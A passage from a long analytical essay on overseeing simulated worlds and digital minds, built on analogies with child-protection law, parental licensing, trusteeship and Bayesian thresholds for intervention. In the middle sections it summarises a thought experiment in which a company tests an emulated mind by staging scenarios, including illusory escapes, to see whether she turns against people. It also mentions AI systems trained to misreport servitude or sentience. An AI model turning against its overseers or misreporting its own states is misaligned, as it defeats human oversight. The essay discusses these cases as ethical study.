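Critics of the fiduciary view also fear the power it would give the state. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, warns that a theory giving the community the last word on children would let public schools teach whatever they liked over parents' objections and let officials overrule parents on medical care. In *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights*, Moschella objects to a proposal by two other scholars that would let the state enforce its view of a child's best interests even when fit parents disagree.

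In principle, Dwyer's conception forbids the state to use children for the community's purposes, just as it forbids parents to use them for their own. But somebody still has to judge what is good for a child, and officials may confuse that with what they themselves prefer. Toomey, in *Parents as Liberal Fiduciaries*, wants to avoid this by treating parenthood as a "liberal trust", in which parents act for the child's welfare without the law endorsing one contested idea of a good life.

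The practical worry, that the state may breach its duty with nobody to hold it to account, is more serious. Ontario's government was in charge of the Dionne quintuplets while it was doing what would have violated its duty to them under any fiduciary theory. Parents who believe that a child is theirs to raise will fight a government harder than a disinterested official would. That is a reason to let them go to court, though the judge can hear them without counting their own interests. In Eve's case, nobody represented her at the first hearing. The appeal court then appointed an official to represent her, and the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada because that official challenged the appeal court's decision. The Supreme Court said that people in her position must have independent representation.

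The 400 inhabitants would need a representative who answered to neither the owner nor the overseer. It would also be sensible to let the owner challenge the overseer in court, since he may be the only outsider who knows the world well enough to notice that it is being run badly. He would have to show that the overseer was hurting the inhabitants, and his own wish to run famines again would not count as grounds.

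### Licensing parents

If nobody has a right to power over a child, the state could check people before giving them that power. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) argues that it should. He thinks a state should license an activity if it could seriously harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and a moderately reliable test of that competence exists. This is why we license drivers and doctors. Raising children meets the first two conditions, and he thinks researchers could develop a good enough test.

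Many people will object that they have a right to have children. LaFollette replies that the most plausible version of this right belongs only to people who will not abuse or neglect a child, and that the licence is meant to identify them. He compares this right to the right to drive, which depends on being able to drive. He accepts that a licence restrains people who have done nothing wrong, but replies that a medical licence does too, and that people who fail could retake the test. The comparison with driving understates the loss, because people who fail a driving test can still travel by other means, while nothing replaces raising a child.

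The test is a bigger difficulty. LaFollette wants to exclude only very bad parents, which is easier than ranking good ones. He cites researchers at Nashville General Hospital who interviewed parents and classed 20 per cent as high-risk. Within a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. But the low-risk group was four times as large, so refusing a licence to everyone in the high-risk group would have missed 44 to 50 per cent of the breakdowns. Unless breakdowns were very common, most of the people refused would have been people who coped.

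LaFollette also points out that we already investigate people who want to adopt, and he calculates that adoptive parents were only a fifth as likely as biological parents to abuse a child. Screening may not explain much of that gap, since adoptive parents all went to great trouble to get a child. But he is right that it's strange to investigate only the parents who seem less dangerous.

LaFollette sees no reason to expect more bias from examiners of parents than from other officials. But in *Re Eve*, La Forest noted that Canada's provincial sterilisation boards had differed in their attitudes to men and women, rich and poor, and different ethnic groups. Enforcement would be an even worse problem. LaFollette suggests that the state might put the babies of unlicensed parents up for adoption, which would break the bond that is Gheaus's reason for leaving newborns with their mothers.

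He would accept a milder scheme, with tax breaks for licensed parents and closer supervision of the rest, if it protected children equally well. Kianpour mentions other alternatives, including public childcare, paid leave, and parental monitoring, which Jurgen De Wispelaere and Daniel Weinstock have defended. In *Why (and How) States Protect Children*, Hadsell (2026) argues that the state may in principle license or monitor parents, but that there are often strong practical reasons not to. The weak test and the fate of the babies are such reasons, and they are enough to defeat strict licensing of parents.

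### Licensing world-owners

Most of these practical reasons disappear when someone applies to start a simulated world. Refusing the application would not separate a baby from its mother, because the inhabitants do not exist yet. An examiner would not have to guess at the applicant's temper either, because the state could require a minimum food supply that the owner cannot switch off, records that an inspector can read, and money set aside to keep the machine running. Engineers can check a program for these features more easily than psychologists can predict cruelty. Britain's licences for animal experiments are a better model than a driving test because they cover more than the person.

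Under the categories in *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, refusing such a licence is preventive, and attaching conditions is mostly protective. The post gives several reasons for prevention. We would probably mistreat digital minds if we made them soon, and respecting the interests of very capable ones might conflict with keeping people safe from them. Prevention might also appeal to people who don't care about digital minds, making it easier to pass into law.

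Dwyer's theory applies differently before and after a world starts. Beforehand, there is nobody inside for the state to represent, so any refusal of a licence falls under the police power, and the state may weigh the applicant's enjoyment, the value of any research and the risk of suffering. Once the inhabitants exist, the state may no longer consider the owner's enjoyment when deciding their private matters. The example world was sold after that point, so the buyer was more like someone adopting 400 people than someone starting a family. An official approving the sale should have asked only whether he would be good for them, which would have been hard to show because he wanted their world for entertainment.

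A fiduciary must also do more than protective governance requires. The post defines mistreatment narrowly, as actively damaging a digital mind's basic interests, such as avoiding pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction. Staging a famine is mistreatment under this definition. Leaving the inhabitants in a drought that the program produced on its own may not be, but a fiduciary would make it rain.

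Licensing could also make some worlds harder to find. The post warns that developers may move to another country or hide the features that regulators look for. If the law required a licence for any world whose inhabitants complained of pain, an owner could avoid needing one by making them unable to complain. Programs that feel nothing might also imitate suffering to gain protection, and the post suggests that protecting too many of them could provoke a backlash that strips protection from the programs that need it. Licensing should therefore depend on how the inhabitants' minds work as well as on what they report, and inspectors would need to be able to examine both.

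## The view that simulated inhabitants are not like children

The owner of the example world wants a parent's freedom, and an overseer acting as *parens patriae* would want the state's power to protect a child. Both compare the inhabitants to children, and critics think the comparison fails in several ways. Some differences weaken the owner's authority, some weaken the overseer's, and some weaken both.

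### Competent adults

Most of the 400 inhabitants are competent adults. The owner has no parental authority over them, for the reason Swan gave about mature agents. The overseer also loses authority, because parens patriae does not normally extend to competent adults.

That does not rule out a rescue. Police officers who free a kidnapped woman are using the police power. They don't become her guardians, and they have no say in where she lives afterwards. An overseer could end the famines on the same basis if a legislature had made it a crime to starve inhabitants, but it could not then manage their lives as an agency manages a foster child's.

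An overseer concerned only with pain could easily overstep this limit. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that some AI systems may have the higher capacities often thought to give human beings their dignity, freedom and equality, and that people who look only at sentience will give such systems too low a standing. The paper extends this claim to systems that feel nothing, which is much more controversial. The 400 both feel and reason, so someone who fed them well but never consulted them would still wrong them.

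### Coming of age

Some people have asked whether the law could treat a new digital mind as a minor, who, unlike a corporation, eventually comes of age. New York defines a neglected child as someone under 18 who is harmed, or in imminent danger of harm, because a parent or other responsible person fails to take a minimum degree of care over such things as food, clothing, shelter and schooling. For a digital mind, food and shelter might mean electricity and computing power. A training method that did lasting emotional damage might count as abuse, and putting the mind to work in its first years might count as child labour.

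These protections would be useful to an immature mind. But a fixed age makes sense only because human beings mature at roughly the same rate. A copy of a 40-year-old's brain would be a minor on the day it first ran, while a mind built never to mature would lose its protection at 18. The maker of a world full of competent adults could also claim 18 years of parental authority over them. A better rule would test what each inhabitant can understand, separately for different kinds of decision.

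### Dependence that growing up does not end

A simulated inhabitant depends on whoever controls the machine as much in adulthood as in childhood. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, examines this problem in emulations, which are minds made by copying the structure of a scanned brain into software. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he may withhold it as he likes. She becomes less vulnerable if other people can also supply it or if rules limit his freedom to refuse, but not by becoming wiser.

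Adults accept some vulnerability, as airline passengers do, but they choose to fly and the flight ends in a few hours. Chomanski points out that nobody can ask an emulation for consent before making it, and that it may be vulnerable for as long as it exists. To decide whether anyone may create such a being, he imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill it by pressing a button, even after it has grown up.

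Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. In our world, the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar selfish reasons to behave well.

The owner cannot base his authority on this kind of dependence, because he could then keep that authority forever by refusing to share the controls. The overseer's position is weaker too. Chomanski distrusts any plan that puts emulations in the care of a single agency, because inspectors and legislators are as fallible as scientists. He is especially doubtful about copying child protection, partly because makers of emulations would probably lack a parent's affection.

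He would prefer that protectors compete for emulations. Emulations who earned money could pay an agency to protect them and switch to a rival if it served them badly, or they could choose their citizenship and pay their taxes to that government. The agencies would have a reason to look for hidden worlds, perhaps by monitoring electricity use. For animal-like minds that cannot sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue abusive makers and keep part of the damages, though he recognizes that these outsiders would then profit from abuse.

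Competition between agencies might work well for emulations who already have jobs and bank accounts. The 400 simulated inhabitants have no money that anyone outside the simulation would accept, and they do not know that an outside world exists. Before any agency could offer them a contract, somebody would have to make the owner let them communicate with outsiders and leave. Chomanski's proposal is therefore better as a check on an overseer than as a replacement for one.

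### Beings made for use

Some parents have had children to get help on the farm, but this gives them no right to their adult children's labour. The maker of a simulated world may create its inhabitants to be workers, test subjects or entertainment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes owning an AI from being its guardian, who would be a fiduciary. The buyer of the example world wants both an owner's powers and the trust courts give a guardian.

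Pruss (2026) argues that creating a person for any purpose of ours, even so that the person can live its own free life, treats that person as a mere means. This seems too strong, since it might also condemn a couple who have a child so that she can enjoy life. Pruss could reply that parents do not design their child as an artefact. But a less strict principle is enough to object to making people go hungry for fun.

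*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a less obviously wicked purpose. In its story, a company builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of brain scans and plans to sell her labour. The company first has to align her goals with human ones. It puts her in staged situations to see whether she will turn against people, sometimes letting her believe she has escaped. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. One stage takes just under two calendar years, but about 10 million years of Emma's own time.

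Bradley and Saad find ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own ends, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against making and aligning such a mind, though they don't think ethical alignment is impossible or that the company should release her unaligned. In their view, even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human being's would require the company to justify what it does to her.

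Bradley and Saad object to the idea that the company could make up for all this by giving Emma pleasure. They argue that a gift does not usually cancel a wrong, and that making the Emma who goes on sale happy does not help the earlier Emmas whom the company deleted.

Several things on their list happen to every child. Parents watch toddlers all day, stop them leaving the house and shape their values, and no five-year-old can vote. We accept this because it is mainly for the child's good and ends as she grows up. But Emma ends up with the abilities of an adult, and the company treats her this way to make her safe and saleable. Calling the process her upbringing would make it sound far more innocent than it is.

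The Emma argument therefore weakens the owner's authority. It would also weaken the overseer's if the overseer used the same methods to make inhabitants safe. There is at least a serious reason for caution with Emma, because she will work in the outside world and could do great damage there. That reason hardly applies to the 400, because they can't affect anything outside their world.

### Designed contentment

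Perhaps the company could make Emma want the life it plans for her. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument from a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its makers gave it an overwhelming desire to dive into the Sun and send back data, and it knows this and is delighted. Bradley and Saad doubt that such a desire makes the mission acceptable, especially if the probe never had a chance to reflect on its values and change them. Emma's case is worse, because the company cannot get her consent to the process that makes her willing to consent, and it must deceive her throughout.

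In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that makers should not generally design persons to be safe and aligned, however happy those persons are. His example is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who devotes herself to a sick girl and ends up in a junkyard, serenely content with her years of service. He reasons that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, so nobody can count on them always to serve someone else's.

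Elsewhere he accepts that makers are not quite parents. A parent may give a child broccoli when she wants ice cream because the child cannot yet reason maturely, but the maker of an adult mind cannot give that reason. But a maker may have shaped the mind's desires far more than any parent could, and so has more responsibility for checking that they are good for it. He imagines a mind that wants only to press a button that turns its surroundings from blue to red and back. Its maker ought to intervene, but rewriting the desire would override the mind's autonomy, so the maker may have to persuade it slowly to want something else.

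Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, are more willing to allow designed desires. They acknowledge that many people would object to parents using genetic engineering to set a child's inclinations. But those parents could leave the child's natural inclinations alone, whereas a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences. A well-designed digital mind might also avoid the conflict an engineered child could have between buried wishes and the ones her parents chose. These are good points about creating a new mind, but they don't justify an owner rewriting someone who already lives in his world, because he could leave her as she is.

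Owners would have good reason to program contentment into their inhabitants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers may train AI systems to say that they prefer servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are. If the 400 told an inspector that they loved the famines, their answer would be a weak defence for the owner. But an overseer who blames every cheerful answer on programming could dismiss the inhabitants' objections to the overseer's own plans in the same way.

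### Memory, speed and copies

Child-protection caseworkers rely on interviews, and a violent father cannot make his daughter forget that he hit her. The owner of a simulation, however, can erase a famine from the memories of all 400 inhabitants, so interviewing them would reveal nothing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against harmful changes to a mind by having an earlier saved version of it review the effects and approve or veto the changes. This is attractive because the saved version has not undergone the change, but somebody would have to wake the saved inhabitant to ask her, and then decide what should happen to her afterwards.

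Simulated inhabitants may live too fast for an overseer to respond in time. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with human abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than we do. At 1,000 times our speed, an infant inhabitant would turn 18 in less than a week, and a year-long famine would end in about nine hours. If an official took emergency control on a Friday and a judge reviewed the decision on Monday, the inhabitants would have lived under that official for about eight years. An overseer would therefore have to slow or pause a fast world before doing anything else.

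Copying also makes removal less final, because an owner who hands over the world may keep a backup and start the same 400 people again that evening. Even without an overseer, Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push owners to delete older minds and use the hardware for more productive ones. Many digital minds could then be adults with very short lives.

Nobody has ever trusted parents with powers like these, so the usual reasons for deferring to parents do not apply to these powers. The overseer still has grounds to act, but it can't simply copy a child-protection agency's procedures.

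### A society of their own

Unlike children, simulated inhabitants could form a government. Suppose the 400 inhabitants elect a council that stores grain, settles quarrels and looks after orphans. An overseer who treated each of them as a separate ward would be ignoring the institution they had set up to look after themselves, as an occupying army might dismiss a country's government before feeding its people.

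If one of the inhabitants beats his son, the council can deal with it. The overseer is needed for matters beyond the council's power, mainly the owner's conduct. The council may be corrupt, or the owner may have written its rules, so the overseer should not assume that it represents everyone. But a working council weakens both the owner's and the overseer's claims to rule. The owner's orders compete with those of a body the inhabitants chose, and the overseer needs a special reason to override the council.

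### Adults whom governments called children

Governments have often justified ruling other societies by comparing their people to children. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults should be free to run their own lives. He excluded children and whole societies where he thought the race was "in its nonage", meaning legally under age. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern those societies if the aim was to improve them.

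American courts described Native American nations as wards of the United States. An 1867 treaty had promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that they would lose no more of their shared land unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress later opened the land to settlers, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued because too few men had agreed. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could override the treaty and that judges must presume it had acted in "perfect good faith" towards its wards. Courts also presume that parents act in good faith, but Congress was giving the wards' land to its own voters.

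Oil made many of the Osage of Oklahoma rich in the early twentieth century. Local courts appointed guardians, usually white, to control the money of Osage adults whom officials considered incompetent. In judging competence, officials relied heavily on how much Native ancestry a person had. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), David Grann cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from their wards before 1925. Guardians had the same legal duty of loyalty as anyone managing a child's money, but that duty did not protect competent adults who should never have had a guardian.

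The owner of the example world has hidden the outside world from the 400, so it would be unjust to count their ignorance of it against their competence. Yet he could call them childlike because they believe the weather is natural, and an overseer could call them childlike because they have never governed themselves without the owner's interference. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone defending special privileges for humans over digital minds to remember how people once used similar positions to justify oppressing other human groups.

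### Three other legal models

The law on adults who lack mental capacity avoids some of these mistakes. Under Britain's Mental Capacity Act, everyone must presume that an adult is capable until someone proves otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity. The Act tests capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be unable to manage investments but able to choose where to live. A guardian's authority can last for life, which suits an inhabitant who never matures. But the model applies only to people whose judgement is impaired, whereas the 400 inhabitants depend on their owner because he has the controls. It also provides for individuals, so it has little to offer a council.

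Animal-cruelty law doesn't require any such defect. It restrains owners directly and protects animals even if they will never grow up or speak. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 bans cruelty and also requires keepers to take reasonable steps to provide things like a suitable diet. A similar duty to simulated inhabitants would cover a drought as well as a staged famine. But the Act allows humane killing, so a law modelled on it might let the owner switch off all 400 inhabitants painlessly. It would also leave them as property and give their council no standing. Chomanski adds that the American Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and that scholars complain of weak enforcement.

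International trusteeship is the only one of the three designed for whole societies. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of other states and called the welfare of their peoples a "sacred trust of civilisation". The United Nations later set up its own version, whose aims included self-government or independence. Inhabitants of a trust territory could petition the Trusteeship Council, which also sent missions to visit the territories. A world-owner might have to report to an overseer on similar terms while the inhabitants prepared to take control of the simulation.

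In principle, international trusteeship fits the 400 better than child protection does, because it could cover competent adults and was meant to end in self-rule. But the League of Nations' version assumed that the peoples concerned could not yet stand by themselves, which repeated the old comparison with children in politer terms. Outside supervision also did not always help. The United States became trustee of the Marshall Islands in 1947 and continued testing nuclear weapons there until 1958. After fallout from a 1954 test made islanders ill, Marshallese petitioners asked the Trusteeship Council to stop the tests, but it recommended precautions and let them continue.

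### Control without childhood

Defenders of the child-protection model can accept all of these differences. They reply that the model requires only a being who depends on someone else to control what it needs. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child-protection services for digital minds, because someone could create, imprison or kill such minds inside a computer without anyone seeing. That reason applies whether or not the victims are immature. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise compares makers with parents because both bring a being into existence without its consent, shape how it thinks and are responsible for its living conditions. All of this remains true when the being is an adult.

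English law has a useful precedent in *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), in which a council alleged that a man in his fifties bullied his elderly parents, controlled who could visit them and pressed his father to sign over the house. The Court of Appeal held that judges may protect adults who are mentally capable but cannot choose freely because someone is coercing them. This power is mainly meant to give such people room to decide for themselves. A judge can, for example, order the bully to stop. The owner of the example world has far more control over the 400 than any son has over his parents, and the 400 have no neighbours outside who might notice coercion.

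This is a good reply, but it defends only part of the model. Coercion gives an overseer reason to investigate the owner and take the weather controls away from him, but not a parent's right to decide what is best for the people the owner coerced. In the English case, a judge who stopped the bullying could not then choose the parents' visitors for them. The reply doesn't help the owner either, because the more the inhabitants depend on him, the more reason there is to supervise him.

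The comparison with childhood is still exact for some inhabitants. An orphaned baby in the example world needs someone to decide for her, and if nobody there will do it, an overseer could act for her as parens patriae. The same is true of an inhabitant whose maker designed her never to mature. An overseer that wanted to move the whole world to another machine could decide for these two, but it would have to tell their adult neighbours the truth and ask them.

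## How strong a suspicion should justify looking in or taking over

Before an overseer can help the 400 inhabitants, somebody has to suspect that they are in trouble, and so far there is only the technician's word. Child-protection law sets a threshold for each step officials may take, and each threshold combines a level of evidence with a level of harm. A teacher may be certain that a pupil goes to bed too late, but no agency will act because the harm is too small. She must report a suspicion that his stepfather is beating him, even though she may be much less sure of it.

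### The rising thresholds

England sets out most of its thresholds in one statute, the *Children Act 1989*. Under section 47, a local authority must make enquiries, which normally include seeing the child, if it has reasonable cause to suspect that the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. If the parents won't cooperate, a court can order an assessment under section 43, again on reasonable suspicion. Removing the child in an emergency generally requires reasonable cause to believe that the child is otherwise likely to suffer significant harm. Belief requires more evidence than suspicion. A care order under section 31, which can last until the child is 18, requires proof.

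American thresholds come from state laws and from court decisions on the Constitution, so they vary more.

| Step | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Anyone may report a concern | Teachers, doctors and certain others must report when they have reasonable cause to suspect abuse or neglect |
| Investigating | Reasonable cause to suspect significant harm (section 47) | A report that would, if true, meet the state's definition of maltreatment |
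| Seeing the child against the parents' wishes | Reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, and no other way to get an adequate assessment (section 43; up to 7 days) | Disputed; several federal appeals courts require a warrant or court order unless there is an emergency |
| Emergency removal | Reasonable cause to believe that significant harm is likely otherwise, or that officials urgently need access which someone is unreasonably refusing (section 44; up to 8 days, plus one extension of up to 7) | Reasonable cause to believe that the child is in imminent danger, with a court hearing soon afterwards |
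| Longer-term care | Proof, on the balance of probabilities, of facts showing actual or likely significant harm from inadequate care (section 31) | A court finding of abuse or neglect, on a standard of proof that varies by state |
| Ending parental rights | A court must find that the child's welfare requires adoption, normally after the section 31 test | At least clear and convincing evidence |

An overseer also needs to define how much harm justifies acting. Section 31 counts ill-treatment and damage to health or development, and the court assesses health or development by comparing the child with a similar child. American federal law sets a minimum definition for the states, covering death, serious physical or emotional harm, sexual abuse and an imminent risk of serious harm. Worlds may differ too much for an overseer to find a similar one, but it could compare the inhabitants' condition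 with their condition in an ordinary year. By that measure, a famine is plainly significant harm, but a hard winter that comes every year may not be.

### Why suspicion is not enough for a care order

Section 31 covers harm that is only likely, but under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), a court cannot act on suspicion alone. A mother's first baby had died at three weeks old, with rib fractures inflicted on at least two occasions. An earlier judge had found that she or her partner was responsible, without deciding which. Years later, when she was living with another man and three children, the local authority applied for care orders based only on the possibility that she had injured the baby.

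The authority lost because a court can predict harm only from facts proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely to be true than not. Lady Hale, in a passage quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, accepted that reasonable suspicion is enough for officials to investigate and even to protect a child temporarily, but not for a care order, which often separates a child from the family permanently. She also stressed how artificial the case was. The earlier judge had found that both adults hid the truth about the baby's death, but the authority had chosen not to argue that the mother failed to protect her. Authorities can usually prove much more than a bare possibility.

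The prediction of future harm can be far less certain than the facts behind it. "Likely" here means a real possibility that nobody can sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the harm. Once a court knows that a father broke one child's arm, a modest chance that he will injure another child can be enough. Similarly, if the overseer proved that the owner had ordered one famine, it would not need to show that another was more probable than not.

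### Getting through the front door

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Except in an emergency, police generally need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause, to enter a home without permission. Courts disagree about whether caseworkers need one too.

In *Calabretta v. Floyd* (1999), a caller told a California agency that they had heard a child scream on two occasions. The mother refused to let a caseworker in. Two weeks after the call, the caseworker returned with a police officer, and they entered over her objection. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had needed a warrant because there was no emergency. The two-week delay made it hard to argue that there was one. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits later took a similar view of caseworkers. In 1993, however, the Fourth Circuit had thought that a caseworker's home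 visit did not call for the same scrutiny as a criminal search. The question seldom reaches a judge because most parents let caseworkers in, often without knowing that they may refuse.

The warrant rule makes sense for homes, where a search exposes a family's belongings to strangers. A world-owner who keeps the machine in a spare bedroom has the same interest in keeping officials out of the room. He has a much weaker interest in keeping them from reading the simulation's records, such as a table of harvests, and they may be able to do that without entering the house. A judge could therefore grant access to the records on less evidence than a search of the house would need.

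### *Santosky* and the risk of error

New York once let courts end parental rights on a preponderance of the evidence, the American name for the balance of probabilities. A judge used that standard to end John and Annie Santosky's rights to their three children, who were already in foster care. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court observed that the standard required no more certainty than an ordinary lawsuit for money. It ruled five to four that ending parental rights requires at least clear and convincing evidence.

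The US Supreme Court reasoned that a standard of proof reflects a judgement about who should bear the risk of a mistake. A preponderance standard divides that risk almost equally. The majority thought this unfair to the parents, because they could lose their children for good and the state had far more money and expertise to prepare its case. If a court wrongly refused to end the parents' rights, the children would usually stay in foster care and the state could try again later.

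Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought this undervalued the children's interest in a stable home, because a mistake in the parents' favour might leave them waiting years for one. This is a strong objection to treating such a case as a contest between parents and the state. The majority's argument is strongest where a decision is irreversible. Congress has gone further for Native American children, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a court ends their parents' rights.

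### Who notices that a child is in trouble

These rules work only if somebody reports a case to the agency, such as a teacher who sees the child nearly every weekday, a doctor who sees an injury, or a neighbour who hears what happens through the wall. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) shows that people who meet children through their jobs made 70.9 per cent of the reports that American agencies accepted in the 2023 fiscal year. Police and others in the legal system made 21.4 per cent, school staff 21.1 per cent and medical staff 11.2 per cent. Parents made 5.7 per cent, other relatives 5.2 per cent, and friends and neighbours 3.5 per cent. Children who reported their own abuse are mostly counted in the remaining 0.4 per cent or so, although many teachers' reports presumably began with something a child told them.

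Child-protection agencies receive fewer reports when fewer adults see children. They accepted 14 per cent fewer reports in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2019, and states most often attributed the drop to the pandemic, which kept many pupils at home.

The latest national figures cover the year to September 2024. The blog Child Welfare Monitor, which criticises recent efforts to scale back child protection, reports in *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) that agencies received an estimated 4.365 million allegations and accepted 47.1 per cent of them. Agencies investigated 2,058,720 reports or gave them a milder response, and found 532,228 children to be victims. The Child Welfare League of America's summary, *The Nation's Children* (2026), gives a lower total of 4,087,496 allegations. The higher figure includes an estimate for states that don't count the allegations they turn away.

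Babies under one were the largest age group among the victims, at 73,087, and are the children least able to tell anyone. Neglect was the most common kind of maltreatment.

American agencies confirmed maltreatment for only 15.8 per cent of the children they investigated or assessed. The total includes siblings about whom nobody had alleged anything and children whose families received help without any ruling on what had happened, so the rest were not all false alarms. Child Welfare Monitor also cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed one. Even so, the agencies look into many families for each child they confirm as a victim.

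Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37.4 per cent of American children, and 53 per cent of Black children, experience a child-protection investigation by the age of 18. The estimate describes a hypothetical child who grew up under the rates of first investigation recorded at each age between 2003 and 2014. It covers all investigations, confirmed or not, according to *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*, a release from Kim's university, WashU. A low threshold for looking in therefore exposes many families, and Black families disproportionately, to the disruption that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit feared.

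Confirmed cases are a poor measure of how much abuse there is. Maine's rate of confirmed victims is more than ten times New Jersey's, which is unlikely to mean that its parents are ten times as abusive. New York has raised its standard for confirming a case from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, find that confirmed sexual abuse has fallen by 70 per cent since 1993 and physical abuse by 63 per cent, and report that researchers have not agreed on why. An overseer that counted only confirmed cruelty would also struggle to tell whether a decline meant that owners had become kinder or that its inspectors required stronger evidence.

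### Witnesses for a sealed world

All the teachers and doctors in a sealed world live inside it. They are starving with everyone else and think the weather is responsible, so an overseer would need other sources of information.

The owner's staff, such as technicians, are the most obvious people to report cruelty. A legislature could require them to report it, as teachers must report suspected child abuse, and protect those who break a confidentiality agreement to do so. California already requires commercial computer technicians to report sexual images of children they find at work. But some owners will have no staff, and others will hire friends who also enjoy cruelty.

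Anonymous reporting would encourage frightened employees to come forward. Critics of anonymous reports about parents think too many are frivolous or malicious, and Texas and Arkansas banned such reports shortly before the 2024 fiscal year. Allegations then fell from 249,283 to 233,112 in Texas and from 63,732 to 57,371 in Arkansas. The figures don't show how many of the missing allegations were true. An overseer could instead take a technician's name and keep it from the owner, though in a company with one technician the owner would guess who made the report.

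Firms that rent out computers could also report suspicions. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they know of it, but does not make them search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 21.3 million in 2025 and passed on more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Private companies can therefore report on a huge scale, but someone has to sort the reports.

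Companies can recognise many abuse images automatically by matching them to images already on file, but they cannot recognise a simulated famine this way. From outside, a hosting firm may see only that a customer is using a lot of electricity and memory, and if the customer encrypts the program, the firm cannot see even a count of deaths. Hosting firms can therefore more easily tell an overseer that a large simulated world exists than how its inhabitants are doing.

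The inhabitants know best whether they are hungry, so the overseer could require every world to include a complaints channel that the owner cannot read or block. To use it, the inhabitants would have to know that someone outside was listening. Telling 400 people that their world is a simulation would change their lives greatly, and an overseer should hesitate to do that just so they can complain. The overseer could instead have a program search their ordinary letters and conversations for signs of distress, but that would put innocent people under permanent surveillance. Owners could also erase memories or design inhabitants who never complain, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the inhabitants were treated well.

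Since all these witnesses are unreliable, routine inspection is more attractive for worlds than for families. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that a San Francisco tenant could refuse a housing inspector who had no warrant. But it also held that a judge could issue the warrant based on the age and condition of buildings in the area, without any reason to suspect that tenant's home. An overseer could likewise inspect a random sample of worlds, perhaps as a condition of the owner's licence. It would check harvests and deaths first and go no further if they looked normal. The inhabitants need never notice these checks, whereas regular visits to every family would frighten many children.

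### What a warning is worth

Suppose the overseer has a program that looks for signs of cruelty, such as sudden jumps in the death rate. It catches 90 per cent of cruel worlds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. That sounds accurate enough to act on, but the meaning of a flag depends on how common cruel worlds are. If *p* is the proportion of worlds that are cruel, the probability that a flagged world is cruel is:

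0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The calculation is easier to follow with 100,000 worlds.

| | If 1 world in 1,000 is cruel | If 1 world in 20 is cruel |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel worlds | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cruel worlds flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Other worlds flagged | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Probability that a flagged world is cruel | about 1.8% | about 49% |

When cruelty is rare, nearly all flags come from decent worlds because there are so many of them, so an overseer that took control of every flagged world would be wrong more than 98 times in 100. When cruelty is common, the same flag alone nearly meets the balance-of-probabilities standard.

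Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, because no such worlds exist to count. If they did, random inspections would show which is closer, which is a second reason to hold them. Reports from staff and hosting firms could not, because they would come mostly from worlds where somebody had already noticed something.

A weak flag is still a good reason to look again. Suppose cruel worlds are rare and a second, equally accurate test flags the same world. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the probability of cruelty rises from 1.8 per cent to about 24 per cent, and a third flag would take it to about 85 per cent. But tests often share a weakness. Two programs that both count deaths would both flag a world whose inhabitants were dying peacefully after unusually long lives, so the second test should look at something different, such as whether the granaries are empty.

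### When it pays to act

The overseer also needs to know how high the probability should be before it does something. Let *C* be the cost of intervening in a world where nothing is wrong, and *H* the harm that intervention prevents in a cruel one. If the probability of abuse is *p*, intervening prevents *pH* of harm on average, and on average it wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is larger when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

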